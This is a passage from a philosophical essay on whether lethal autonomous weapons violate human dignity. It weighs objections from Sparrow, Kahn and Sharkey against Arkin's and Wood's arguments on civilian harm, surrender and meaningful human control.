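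Zając turns these complaints into a rule that anyone who alleges a violation of dignity must describe how it happens and show that the harm is serious enough to forbid in war. He also leans towards the stronger claim that every violation of dignity consists in some other serious wrong. It would then be nonsense to say, "None of my rights were violated but my human dignity was."

The rule is reasonable, but the stronger claim weakens the dignity objection less than it seems to. Birnbacher ties dignity to a list of basic rights and says that people extend this list over time, usually in response to new threats, including technological ones. An objector can argue that selection by machine is one of these threats and that we should recognise a right against it. She still has to justify that right, but its absence from the present list does not prove her wrong.

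Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, make a similar complaint about AI in general. The European Union's AI Act uses the word "dignity" six times without defining it, and writers have invoked it to argue both for and against robots that care for old people. Rueda and colleagues think people often say "dignity" when they mean something more specific, such as equality, personal autonomy or the loss of human contact, and recommend naming that concern instead. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that it is not difficult to use the word precisely.

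We can apply Rueda and colleagues' advice to the arguments against autonomous weapons. Koch's argument that a killer should be aware of killing a human being, and Sparrow's that sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt for them, are no weaker without the word "dignity". But someone who says only that death by algorithm is undignified has no argument without that word.

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker adds that the concept of dignity is surprisingly recent. Citing the philosopher Remy Debes, he says that before 1850 hardly anyone used the English word to mean a worth that people have without earning it. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes rarely used it in that sense. Baker also notes that China's written submissions to the UN expert group included essentially every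 objection in an ICRC summary except the one about dignity.

This history suggests that people can identify a grave wrong and act against it without the word "dignity". It doesn't show that the wrong is imaginary, since the abolitionists were right about slavery whatever they called it. Kahn is sceptical about a complete ban but thinks it is a mistake to ridicule the concept, and he notes that Schopenhauer was already mocking talk of the "dignity of man" in the nineteenth century. Kahn needs only the idea that people have a high moral standing that seriously restricts how others may treat them, which is definite enough for comparing weapons.

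### Civilians who live under the threat

Birnbacher thinks autonomous weapons could violate dignity, but he denies that a machine's decision to kill is demeaning in itself. On his account, dignity guarantees a basic minimum: freedom from severe humiliation, some freedom to act and decide, help in severe need, a tolerable quality of life, and protection from being used merely as a means. Civilians living within reach of these weapons might suffer such dread that they lose even a minimal quality of life. Usually only one side has the weapons, nobody can predict or understand what they will do, and they may fail to distinguish civilians from fighters. Sharkey compares this mental pain to torture.

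This account meets Zając's rule, because it identifies the victims and explains what happens to them. But it does not single out autonomous weapons. Sharkey points out that piloted drones and remote-controlled missiles can cause the same dread. Some causes of this dread, such as a weapon's poor ability to distinguish civilians from fighters, are also faults that engineers might fix.

The account also does not cover the five soldiers, because the missile kills them before they can dread anything. Birnbacher excludes soldiers anyway because he considers them "part of the game". Zając shares his scepticism about the dignity objection but rejects this reason for it, because an enemy who may kill a soldier can still wrong him by the manner of the killing, for example by treachery. A sceptic therefore has to show that killing soldiers with autonomous weapons does not wrong them in this way.

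### The trenches and the hidden switch

Adam Saxton (a different writer from Saxon) asks in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* (2016) whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the mud of the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers killed by autonomous guns would. He argues that war undermines dignity anyway, because commanders deliberately sacrifice lives to achieve military aims.

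The example of the trenches counts against the view that machine killing is wrong because it is ugly. It doesn't refute Koch or Sparrow, who accept that the deaths may be physically identical. Saxton himself still thinks autonomy might endanger dignity by changing the relationship between weapons and their operators. Even a sentry gun in fully autonomous mode does nothing until a commander decides to install it. But if weapons could deploy themselves, people might no longer decide where, when or how they were used. That worry is about losing human control over a war, however, and the commander who launched a single missile had not lost that control.

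Baker raises a different difficulty. He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control. When such a weapon killed someone, only the people who set its mode would know whether it had acted autonomously. Everyone else could say only that the attack might have violated the victim's dignity.

Baker accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom violates his neighbour's privacy without being caught. But he finds it awkward to base rules for something as crude as war on a violation that outsiders cannot detect, when the existing rules mostly aim to reduce physical harm. This is a bigger problem for Sparrow's argument than for Asaro's. Asaro wants a human to make the decision, and whether someone did so is a fact even if it is hard to prove. But people would find it hard to treat the position of a switch they cannot see as an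 insult, as Sparrow's argument requires.

### Kahn's test

Even Ulgen, who opposes these weapons, asks in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* what makes them different from a rifle or a missile. To answer this, Leonard Kahn writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, opponents need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. If some autonomous weapons lacked the property, the objection would not cover them. If other weapons shared it, the objection would apply to them too. If the property were sometimes compatible with dignity, using an autonomous weapon might be as well.

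Kahn says that opponents have struggled to agree on such a property. The table below compares five weapons on four candidate properties, based on how armed forces typically use the weapons against people. "Launch" means pulling the trigger of a rifle or laying a mine. A human is "present" if someone on the attacking side is at the scene or watching it.

| Weapon | Victim's identity unknown | Victim not yet determined at launch | No human present at the moment of attack | Machine selection by profile |
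|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Usually | Rarely | No | No |
| Artillery | Usually | Often | Often | No |
| Cruise missile | Often | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | Usually | Crudely, by pressure |
| Autonomous weapon | Usually | Yes | Often | Yes |

Not knowing the victim's identity cannot set AI weapons apart, because riflemen also seldom know whom they are shooting. If such anonymity violated dignity, nearly all killing in war would violate it.

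A more promising objection is that nobody has determined who the victim will be. This does not apply to most rifle fire, since a soldier who aims at a man has determined whom he is trying to kill. But it does apply to a gun crew shelling a crossroads, who have not determined who will be there when the shells land. It also applies to laying a mine, which may kill someone who was not yet born when it was laid.

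The absence of a human operator does not distinguish autonomous weapons from others. Mines and cruise missiles usually strike with no operator present, while an operator may sit beside an autonomous sentry gun and watch it fire. If absence were the problem, assigning someone to watch would solve it, even if that person never intervened.

Selection by profile comes closest to singling out autonomous weapons. They all select targets this way, and rifles, ordinary shells and cruise missiles do not. The objector has to specify that the weapon selects people, because the Phalanx also matches targets to a profile, and nobody thinks shooting down a missile violates dignity. The landmine is then the only remaining counterexample. Sparrow describes a spectrum of autonomy with anti-personnel mines at one end, since a mine "decides" when to explode using a pressure sensor. Combining the four properties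 doesn't exclude mines, because a mine typically has all of them.

### "The older weapons are wrong too"

An opponent of autonomous weapons might accept all this and conclude that landmines, and perhaps much artillery fire, also violate dignity. That would not weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, just as the cruelty of napalm does not weaken the case against poison gas. Kahn's test shows what it would take for dignity to single out autonomous weapons, but using them could be wrong even if dignity does not single them out.

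An objector who gives this reply must condemn other weapons too, and which ones depends on the property she relies on. If the wrong is killing someone whose identity is unknown, she has to condemn the rifle, and her position is close to pacifism. Some people accept this. Sharkey cites the political scientist Andreas Hasenclever, who holds that dignity requires us to abolish war. If the wrong is launching an attack before anyone has determined who will die, she can allow aimed rifle fire but must reject mines and much shelling, which would be a coherent rule that few armies would accept.

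A defender of the dignity objection concedes least if she bases it on selection by profile, because she then has to extend it only to mines, and most states have already renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty. But that treaty offers little precedent for an argument from dignity, because the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions relied on the principle of distinction, as Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). People condemned mines because they kill children and farmers, often long after a war has ended.

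To find out whether mines also violate dignity, we would have to imagine a mine that killed only enemy soldiers and disarmed itself when the fighting stopped. Many people would probably still dislike it, but it is much less clear that they would think it wronged a soldier more than a shell that landed on him by chance.

Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to rely less on the principle of distinction between civilians and soldiers, partly because arguing from it implies that attacking soldiers with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are safe. They prefer the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. This avoids that implication, but its defenders must either explain why a mine does not make such a decision or admit that it does.

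### "Selection by machine is new"

The other reply is that autonomous weapons have a property that no earlier weapon had. Heyns calls death by algorithm a new case that challenges assumptions built into our ethical, legal and religious systems. Haiden suggests that these weapons are novel because they make their own choices and could use machine learning to develop their own strategies. For this reply to work, the objector has to describe target selection in a way that excludes mines.

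Someone who thinks autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that mines do not could say that a mine only reacts, while an autonomous weapon compares several features before it strikes. But engineers could improve a mine step by step, adding a sensor that recognises children and then another that recognises civilian clothes. On this view, the mine would at some point begin to select its victims and so violate their dignity, even though each change had made it less likely to kill the wrong person. Purves and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about their selective mine, but most people would need a strong argument to believe it.

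She could instead reserve "selection" for weapons that form their own strategies, as Haiden describes. That excludes the mine, but also the missile in the target-profile version, which matches what it senses to features that a person chose. Only some autonomous weapons would then have the property. Lundgren and Wood would add that no machine makes choices in the morally relevant sense, in which case none of them might have it.

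A third, more plausible possibility is that an autonomous weapon takes over a judgment that a human used to make. A missile that searches for soldiers does part of the job of a soldier at a screen. But a minefield also takes over a human judgment, since it does part of the job of a sentry, who would have looked to see who was coming.

Even if the objector finds a way to exclude mines, she still has to show that the new property always conflicts with dignity, and the property's being new does not make it wrong. The arguments in the earlier sections were meant to explain why it is wrong, but most of them depend on other properties. Koch is concerned that nobody is aware of the particular people who die, which is also true of shells fired at a map square. Leveringhaus is concerned that nobody can relent once the attack is under way, which is also true of a bomb after its release. So the property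 that comes nearest to singling out autonomous weapons does not explain the wrong, and other weapons share the properties that might explain it.

Sparrow's argument about contempt is a partial exception, because people could come to see selection by machine as an insult while still accepting artillery. But conventions can change, so this would not show that such selection always conflicts with dignity. Jenkins and Purves, who criticise Sparrow, consider the difference from accepted weapons illusory. Kahn concludes more narrowly that dignity sometimes forbids autonomous weapons and sometimes permits or even requires them.

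The comparison with older weapons helps sceptics much less in policing. Police do not shell crossroads, lay mines or launch cruise missiles, so the relevant comparison is with an officer's gun. An officer normally knows whom he is aiming at, is there when he fires, and has selected that person himself, so a target-profile weapon does stand out. An objector who said that older weapons were wrong too would have little to condemn in policing, because police already avoid the weapons that make the comparison awkward in war.

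### Which human?

The entries for the rifle seem reassuring partly because we tend to imagine a good soldier holding it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons consistently make this mistake. They assume a soldier who sees accurately, understands rationally, is immune to anger and fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, because biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger and uncertainty. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have or will.

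Heller applies this charge to predictions about results and also to objections of principle, such as the claim that a combatant may use lethal force only if he suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice. The philosopher Patrick Lin raises a similar doubt in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), since nobody asks soldiers to weigh the gravity of each shot. Zając says that the personal relationship Sparrow looks for between enemies is missing from almost all modern combat, and that we should compare machines with soldiers as they are.

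Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that the critique does not require faith in human goodness. This seems right about some versions of the critique. Asaro, for instance, would keep human judges while admitting that they make mistakes. Someone who believes that a moral agent must take responsibility for each decision to kill can accept everything Heller says about human psychology. His prediction that machines will obey the law better doesn't refute their view either, because their objection is one of principle.

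The charge is a more serious problem for an objector whose argument depends on a contrast between weapons. If she says that a rifleman recognises his enemy's humanity and a machine cannot, she is describing what riflemen can do, and perhaps what a few of them do. A gunner who fires at muzzle flashes has the same capacity but doesn't use it, so killing without that recognition is not unique to machines.

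### Against dignity, but not uniquely

Amanda Sharkey accepts much of the sceptics' case without concluding that dignity is irrelevant. She considers three answers to whether autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that other weapons do not. The first is that all war violates dignity. The second is that any weapon that causes extreme suffering or humiliation does, including chemical and nuclear weapons. The third is that autonomous weapons violate it in a distinct way, because a machine cannot understand the value of the lives it takes. She thinks it is unclear how to choose between these answers, and treats this as a reason not to rest the case for a ban on dignity alone.

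Sharkey herself thinks autonomous weapons do offend against dignity, in several ways, but are "not unique in this respect". She explains one of these ways using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of ten capabilities. Sharkey thinks autonomous weapons would damage at least four of them: living a life of normal length, moving about freely, having an emotional life not blighted by fear, and having some control over one's surroundings. Other weapons can damage these capabilities too, as can technologies outside war. She has argued elsewhere that leaving old people entirely to the care of robots would also be contrary to their dignity.

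This account fits a village under constant threat better than it fits the five soldiers. The missile ends their lives early, but so would a rifle, and we learn nothing from their deaths about fear or freedom of movement. The only claim in Sharkey's position that still applies to them is that the machine could not value their lives, and she does not insist that this separates it from other weapons.

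She still supports a ban, mainly because of her doubts about what machines can understand, and regards the risk to dignity as one reason among many. Someone who shares her view can therefore oppose autonomous weapons without claiming that a soldier killed by one suffers an indignity that a soldier killed by artillery does not.

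## The view that respect lies in how the weapon behaves

Most sceptics only want to remove dignity from the case against autonomous weapons. As Perišić observes, people who oppose a total ban do not necessarily believe that the weapons conform to human dignity. A few writers do believe this, at least about weapons much better than today's, and think dignity could even oblige an army to use them.

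On this view, respecting people means doing what we owe them. An army owes it to civilians not to attack them and to surrendering enemies not to shoot them. A commander who chooses the method of attack less likely to break these obligations takes the people he might kill more seriously, even if that method uses a machine that has no idea what a person is. Similarly, a hospital that stops measuring doses hurriedly by hand and buys an accurate pump shows its patients more care, even though the pump doesn't care about them.

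### Soldiers without fear or anger

Suppose a car drives fast towards a checkpoint at night. The guard has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or has missed the sign. If he waits and the driver is a bomber, he and his friends may die. A machine in his place could let the car come closer, because an army can accept the loss of a machine.

This is the first of six reasons that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives for thinking that robots may one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Engineers can also build robots without the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgement, and equip them with better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls. Robots can combine information from many sources faster than a person could. They need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore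 or distort whatever doesn't fit their existing beliefs. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship Vincennes in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes, and its presence might deter some crimes.

Arkin compares these hopes with how soldiers behave now. For a 2006 report, the US Surgeon General's office surveyed American soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the troops thought all non-combatants should count as insurgents. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as calmer ones.

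The link with anger supports Arkin, since a machine does not get angry. But these are mostly reports of attitudes, kicks and broken property, not of unlawful killings, and they cannot show how a machine would have behaved in the same streets. Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists, such as pressure from above to produce a high body count, would also remain if machines did the fighting. A commander under that pressure could widen the target profile, and the machine would then kill the wrong people even though it felt no anger.

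Several of the six reasons support remote control equally well. A drone pilot is also out of danger and can use the same sensors. Arkin answers that there are documented abuses of Predator and Reaper drones even with a human operator directly in charge. Sparrow notes that drone pilots have accidents through boredom and fatigue, and that an enemy can attack the communications that remote control depends on. The case for autonomy itself is therefore strongest where the communications link is likely to fail or where the operator's judgement is the problem.

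Arkin's conclusion is also more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expects machines to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow, well-defined situations. He doesn't expect them ever to be perfectly ethical. If they did outperform soldiers, he thinks there might be a moral imperative to use them, and he compares this to Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided munitions in cities. In the meantime he supports a moratorium, and he has also said he would not be averse to a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian casualties.

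Arkin's own design includes an "ethical governor", software meant to keep the weapon within legal and ethical limits. Sparrow objects that ethics is not a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. How many civilian deaths are permissible in an attack, for example, depends on what the attacker hopes to gain, what other weapons he has and what will happen if he waits. Arkin can reply that a machine need not weigh these factors to behave well in a narrow setting. But then a commander has to settle these questions beforehand, and the machine has to stop when circumstances change so much that the commander's answers no longer apply.

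### Kahn's responsible combatant

Kahn doubts that opponents can find a property that sets autonomous weapons apart, but he agrees with them that the weapons raise a real concern about dignity. His own proposal, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, is a standard that any attack in a just war must meet to show basic respect:

1. The attack is militarily necessary.
2. It involves a distinction between combatants and non-combatants.
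3. It does not target non-combatants for harm.
4. It keeps any incidental harm to non-combatants to a minimum.

An autonomous weapon meets Kahn's standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it. If the attack was necessary, the missile that kills the five soldiers meets the standard, and so does the same missile when a soldier aims it by hand. By this standard, the two killings therefore show the same basic respect.

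The four conditions don't require an attack to be proportionate. An attack could keep civilian deaths as low as possible and still kill forty civilians to destroy one lorry. The law forbids this as disproportionate, and a responsible combatant would refuse to do it, so Kahn could easily add a fifth condition. The conditions also barely cover enemy soldiers, though the first presumably protects a man who has surrendered, since killing him is no longer necessary.

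Kahn tests the idea with the case of an officer who is fighting a just war and must capture a position. The officer believes that the only soldiers available will fail to respect the difference between fighters and civilians, but he also has machines that distinguish the two very accurately. Kahn thinks that dignity permits the officer to send the machines, and requires him to if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians.

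Kahn also considers a company that would probably behave well, since his earlier cases might seem to depend on bad soldiers. The machines are still more accurate, and he thinks the officer must use them unless some other consideration counts against it. He relies on the principle that, when several methods would achieve the same legitimate objective, we have some reason to choose the one most likely to distinguish civilians from fighters. Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept this principle, but they will say that the enemy soldiers' dignity counts against using the machines.

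Kahn replies that some violations of dignity are much worse than others. Torture, rape and enslavement damage a person's most basic ability to direct his own life, and Kahn gives preventing them almost absolute priority over preventing lesser indignities. Even if sending a machine expresses contempt for enemy soldiers, as Sparrow argues, Kahn considers this a lesser indignity because the contempt does not itself damage that ability. He considers passing up a chance to protect civilians a more serious violation because it leads to deaths and injuries.

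This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it is less effective against someone who thinks every person has a right not to die by a machine's selection. On her view, the killing itself is the violation, and nothing damages a person's ability to direct his life more than killing him. Kahn could reply that the enemy soldiers will die whichever method the officer chooses, so using the machine leaves them no worse off. That seems right, but the reply assumes that a wrong must leave its victim worse off, which she denies. Kahn also admits that he asserts the priority "rather dogmatically".

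### A man who raises his hands

Haiden thinks that surrendering to a machine might be more dignified than surrendering to a person, although critics often complain that nobody can plead with a machine. Human captors sometimes abuse, torture or kill their prisoners. A machine that reliably stopped firing when people threw down their weapons would be more predictable, and people would not need to feel humiliated by doing what makes it stop.

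Engineers would first have to solve the difficult problem of making the weapon recognise soldiers who can no longer fight. Sparrow points out that a badly wounded, unconscious soldier can look to a computer just like one lying in ambush. An unconscious man also cannot switch on a radio beacon, which armies might agree to use as a signal of surrender. Limiting the weapon to a small area does not help much either, because there may be wounded men in it. Even if the weapon holds its fire, somebody still has to take the man prisoner, treat his wounds and feed him.

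If one of the five soldiers raised his hands while the missile was on its way, a soldier watching the screen might divert it. If the missile in the target-profile version could not recognise the gesture or turn away, it would do worse than a responsible combatant with the same time to act. Haiden accepts that some weapons, such as intelligent missiles, may lack this ability and suggests that we might ban those, so judging weapons by their behaviour can lead to strict rules.

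A machine's indifference to its own survival matters even more in policing, because officers sometimes shoot out of fear for their lives and a robot never would. But this is mainly an argument for sending a robot in place of an officer, not for letting it choose whom to kill. If the robot can safely wait, a human usually has time to decide. Kahn's conditions don't apply to policing, since police do not divide the public into combatants and non-combatants.

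### The soldiers who could stay at home

The debate usually concerns the people autonomous weapons might kill, but Haiden and Richter (2025), in *Autonomous weapons*, consider the soldiers who would otherwise have to fight. The weapons could keep these soldiers out of danger and spare drone operators work that leaves some with lifelong trauma. Haiden and Richter stress that many countries still draft people against their will. They argue that the usual criticisms of autonomous weapons apply equally to human soldiers and the weapons they control, so these benefits make a strong case against a ban.

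Combat does severe psychological harm to soldiers. Arkin cites figures showing that the United States lost about 504,000 men to psychiatric collapse in the Second World War, after rejecting more than 800,000 others on psychiatric grounds. Another study from that war found that 98 per cent of surviving troops suffered some psychiatric trauma after sixty days of continuous combat.

The point about conscripts also concerns dignity. A government that drafts a man and sends him to die uses him for its own ends without his consent. This fits the Kantian idea of treating someone merely as a means much better than killing an enemy soldier does. If a machine could do the conscript's job, someone who cares about dignity has a serious reason to let it.

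That reason concerns the army's own soldiers and does not show that the enemy suffers no indignity. It also does not always require autonomy, because remote control keeps soldiers out of danger too, though it does not spare them the trauma of killing. An army may also protect its own people at the expense of others. Haiden himself gives the example of governments that relied on air strikes in humanitarian interventions, which kept their soldiers safe but endangered the civilians they had come to protect. An autonomous weapon could reduce the risk to both soldiers and civilians, but only if the army were willing to lose machines to spare civilians.

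### Ten fewer deaths

Suppose that human troops kill three civilians for every ten combatants, and that an autonomous weapon on the same missions kills two. The numbers come from Sparrow's hypothetical comparison of two groups of human fighters. If the army has to kill 100 combatants, its troops will kill 30 civilians and the weapon will kill 20, so using the weapon means ten fewer civilian deaths.

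The machine may not kill the same people, though. If 12 of its 20 victims would have died anyway, it saves 18 people and kills eight who would otherwise have lived. Before the battle nobody knows who these people are, so most civilians would have reason to prefer the machine. A farmer who carries long metal tools might not prefer it if he thought its sensors were likely to mistake them for rifles.

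Someone who objects in principle to killing by machine has to explain why the army should accept the ten extra deaths. She might say that nobody may use such a weapon, however many lives it would save. Heyns compares this to the prohibition of torture, and the German court reasoned similarly when it refused to let the state shoot down hijacked planes with passengers aboard. But in those cases terrorists do the killing that the government fails to prevent, while an army that refuses to use the machine kills the ten civilians with its own troops.

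The absolute bar does very little for the people it is supposed to protect. The hundred combatants die either way. The objector would have to say that the ten civilians died so that human beings, and not a machine, could select a hundred other people to kill. She could reply that the army should not attack at all if it will kill so many civilians. That may be true, but then the attack is wrong whichever way the army carries it out.

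She might say instead that the bar gives way once enough lives are at stake. Sparrow appears to accept something like this when he says that using an evil weapon can be a tragedy even if it saves lives. Then the wrong done to the hundred soldiers outweighs saving ten lives but might not outweigh saving a thousand. It is hard to justify to the ten that they were too few to save, but people who believe in moral limits often accept that a limit can give way in an emergency.

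The threshold is difficult to set because the number of lives saved depends on whether we count one battle or a whole war. If the threshold is 500 lives, no single battle of this size reaches it, but fifty such battles do. Armies buy weapons for whole wars, so the larger total seems more relevant. But over fifty battles the machine also selects 5,000 soldiers, and if it wrongs each of them separately, the number of wrongs grows as fast as the number of lives saved. The question is then whether saving one civilian justifies having a machine rather than a human select ten soldiers who would be killed either way. If the wrong is an insult, it seems clear that it does. Someone who thinks the wrong violates the soldiers' most basic rights may disagree.

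The simplest answer is to use whichever method kills fewer people, which easily favours the machine. But someone who counts only deaths would also have to approve of torture, or of bombing an enemy's family, whenever that saved more lives than it took. They would also have to count deaths from any extra fighting the machine encouraged. If having the machine led the army to kill 150 combatants instead of 100, civilian deaths would return to 30 and the gain would disappear.

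A prohibition that can be overridden seems the most defensible of these answers. It allows that the soldiers may have a real complaint, but it does not let civilians die for the sake of a rule under which those soldiers would be killed anyway. It also requires objectors to consider evidence about how many lives the weapons would save.

### Perfection and consent

Sparrow objects to judging these weapons against what human soldiers usually manage. When innocent lives are at stake, he argues, the standard is perfection. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rules perfectly because they could, even though they seldom do. Sparrow thinks that sending a machine we expect to break the rules is defensible only if nothing matters except the number of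 civilians killed.

His standard applies only to deliberate or negligent killing. The proportionality rule permits unintended civilian deaths that are not excessive. If all the civilian deaths in the example are of this kind, neither the troops nor the machine has violated his standard, and we can compare the numbers of deaths without excusing any crime.

Sparrow is right that a better average excuses nobody if the deaths result from negligence or crime. But a commander can use the average to choose between two methods without excusing anyone. He knows that his troops will break the rules too. Ordering them to behave perfectly, and blaming them when they don't, will not help the people he expected them to kill. Arkin needs to believe only that deaths matter a great deal, not that their number is all that matters. Kahn, who starts from dignity, also believes that deaths matter a great deal.

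Another defense of autonomous weapons is that civilians would choose them. Sparrow replies, as with the drone strikes in Pakistan, that a choice between two threats is not free consent. He imagines a foreign army in Sudan that in effect offers civilians either autonomous weapons or heavily armed nineteen-year-olds who may be badly trained or racist. The civilians would be sensible to choose the weapons, but the army would still have coerced them.

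Sparrow's reply works well against an aggressor, who could remove both threats by withdrawing. It is weaker against an army that has a just cause and cannot avoid fighting near civilians, because that army did not invent the alternative to extract consent. The civilians' preference still does not waive their rights, but it shows what they think is good for them, and an army that claimed to respect them would need a strong reason to ignore it. Sparrow accepts that it would be unsettling if critics who speak for these populations disregarded what they want. He thinks their preference matters only because of the lives at stake, but that is enough for Arkin's argument.

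### Evidence from the field

The argument depends on whether any real weapon achieves a reduction like the one in the example. In 2013 Arkin called his own work "baby-steps", and he had tested his prototype only in simulation. Kahn wrote in July 2022 that there were few if any settings in which we could reasonably expect autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from fighters better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. Heller is confident that machines will eventually obey the law better, but this is a prediction.

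Deptula (2023), a military advocate of autonomous weapons, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that they can hit targets more accurately and misidentify fewer of them. He lists many weapons with some autonomy that armed forces already use, including the Phalanx, the Javelin anti-tank missile and the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area before it attacks. But he gives no figures on whether these weapons kill fewer civilians than troops do on similar missions, and many of the weapons he lists attack vehicles, aircraft or missiles.

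Deptula's best example is from his command over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, when Iraqi forces placed anti-aircraft weapons near legally protected sites. He had his pilots use bombs without explosives, which could destroy the weapons and leave the surroundings intact. This shows that accuracy can save civilians, but human beings chose those targets. He also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets, but a weapon that selects targets can still select the wrong ones.

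Other writers are more tentative. *Trust or Bust* (2024) describes a future of war that is "potentially more precise, ethical, and less costly" in lives. A contributor to the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) said new technology gives armies an unprecedented ability to protect civilians, but only if they invest seriously in testing and in helping human decision-makers understand the civilian surroundings. Leveringhaus considers autonomous weapons problematic at present because they are unpredictable. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* treats unreliability as a reason to limit how, when and where armies may use the weapons, not as grounds for a blanket conclusion.

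By June 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) had drawn attention to a report that fully autonomous drones had killed human soldiers for the first time. The report is evidence that these weapons can kill people, but not that they spare civilians. These advocates give plausible reasons to expect autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians than troops would, but their evidence that a fielded system already does so is weak because they offer no measurement of an improvement.

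Comparing autonomous weapons fairly with human troops would be hard. Armies are likely to try the weapons first in open country, where there are few civilians to hit. Suppose the machines killed two civilians for every ten combatants there, while troops across the whole war killed three. The machines would look safer, but if troops in the same open country killed only one, the machines would be twice as dangerous to civilians. Investigators would also have to establish independently who the dead were, because an army that counted everyone who matched its target profile as a combatant would hide the weapon's mistakes.

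## Who decides when a machine selects the target

Someone may object that no human being decided to take the lives a weapon ended, and counting the lives it saved does not answer her. She assumes this is true of the target-profile version. But the commander chose the area, the profile and the moment of launch, and the five soldiers would have lived if he had chosen differently, so perhaps he did decide to kill them. The approved-list version raises the opposite doubt, because an officer approved the five deaths but may have given them no thought.

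### What counts as control

Both doubts are about meaningful human control. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) attributes the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who was calling on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted humans to control "individual attacks" but said little about what would make their control meaningful. Five years later, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that designers and policy-makers still had no detailed theory of it. The UN expert group now writes of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

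Military writers describe a person's role by its place in a loop. Someone in the loop takes a direct part in each decision. Someone on the loop watches the system work and can override it. A weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch, like the missile in the target-profile version, is off the loop. These labels don't show how much control a person has, since even Asaro's poorly trained operator, who presses a button for each target, is in the loop.

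Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, requires that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who properly understood what was morally at stake. The commander's missile could meet the tracing condition, since he may have understood very well what he was doing. It would fail the tracking condition if it carried on after one of the five dropped his rifle and raised his hands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition.

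### Wood's case for control in advance

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F when a colleague who will fall ill in a cold room is coming. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's health as a reason to change the temperature. If the colleague falls ill, Wood has been forgetful, but he was still in control of the thermostat. He adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and that a soldier still controls his rifle even if the wind moves the bullet.

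Wood himself proposes that people control an autonomous weapon by limiting beforehand what it can do. Some limits are physical. A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits restrict where and when the weapon operates. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are in bed but enemy tanks are still in the fields. The commander can also adjust the target profile by requiring several sensors to agree, raising the confidence the weapon needs before it fires, or loading a list of markings that identify what it must never attack.

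Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where humans set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He says that humans' presence in the policy loop is what matters, not their presence in the firing loop. If a commander wants every armoured vehicle in a map square destroyed and sends a weapon that can do it, the weapon hits each vehicle because he willed it. Wood calls such a weapon a will-extending system. The commander has to understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. He also assumes that armies are trying to obey the law, and he says that none of this is an argument for using the weapons.

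Wood accuses some campaigners of using meaningful human control as a disguised ban. If humans must control each attack, no off-the-loop weapon can qualify, and neither can defences that shoot down missiles faster than a person could react. A weapon that releases several warheads over an area might also fail, since nobody can foresee the conditions each warhead will meet. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but someone concerned with dignity can consistently exempt missile defences. Wood's main examples of autonomous weapons attack tanks, and the dignity objection is strongest where the target profile describes people.

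### Authorship without consideration

By Wood's argument, the commander is responsible for the five soldiers' deaths and could not say afterwards that the missile had chosen them. He wanted armed enemy troops in that area killed, and he used a missile that he had good reason to think would kill them and nobody else, which it did.

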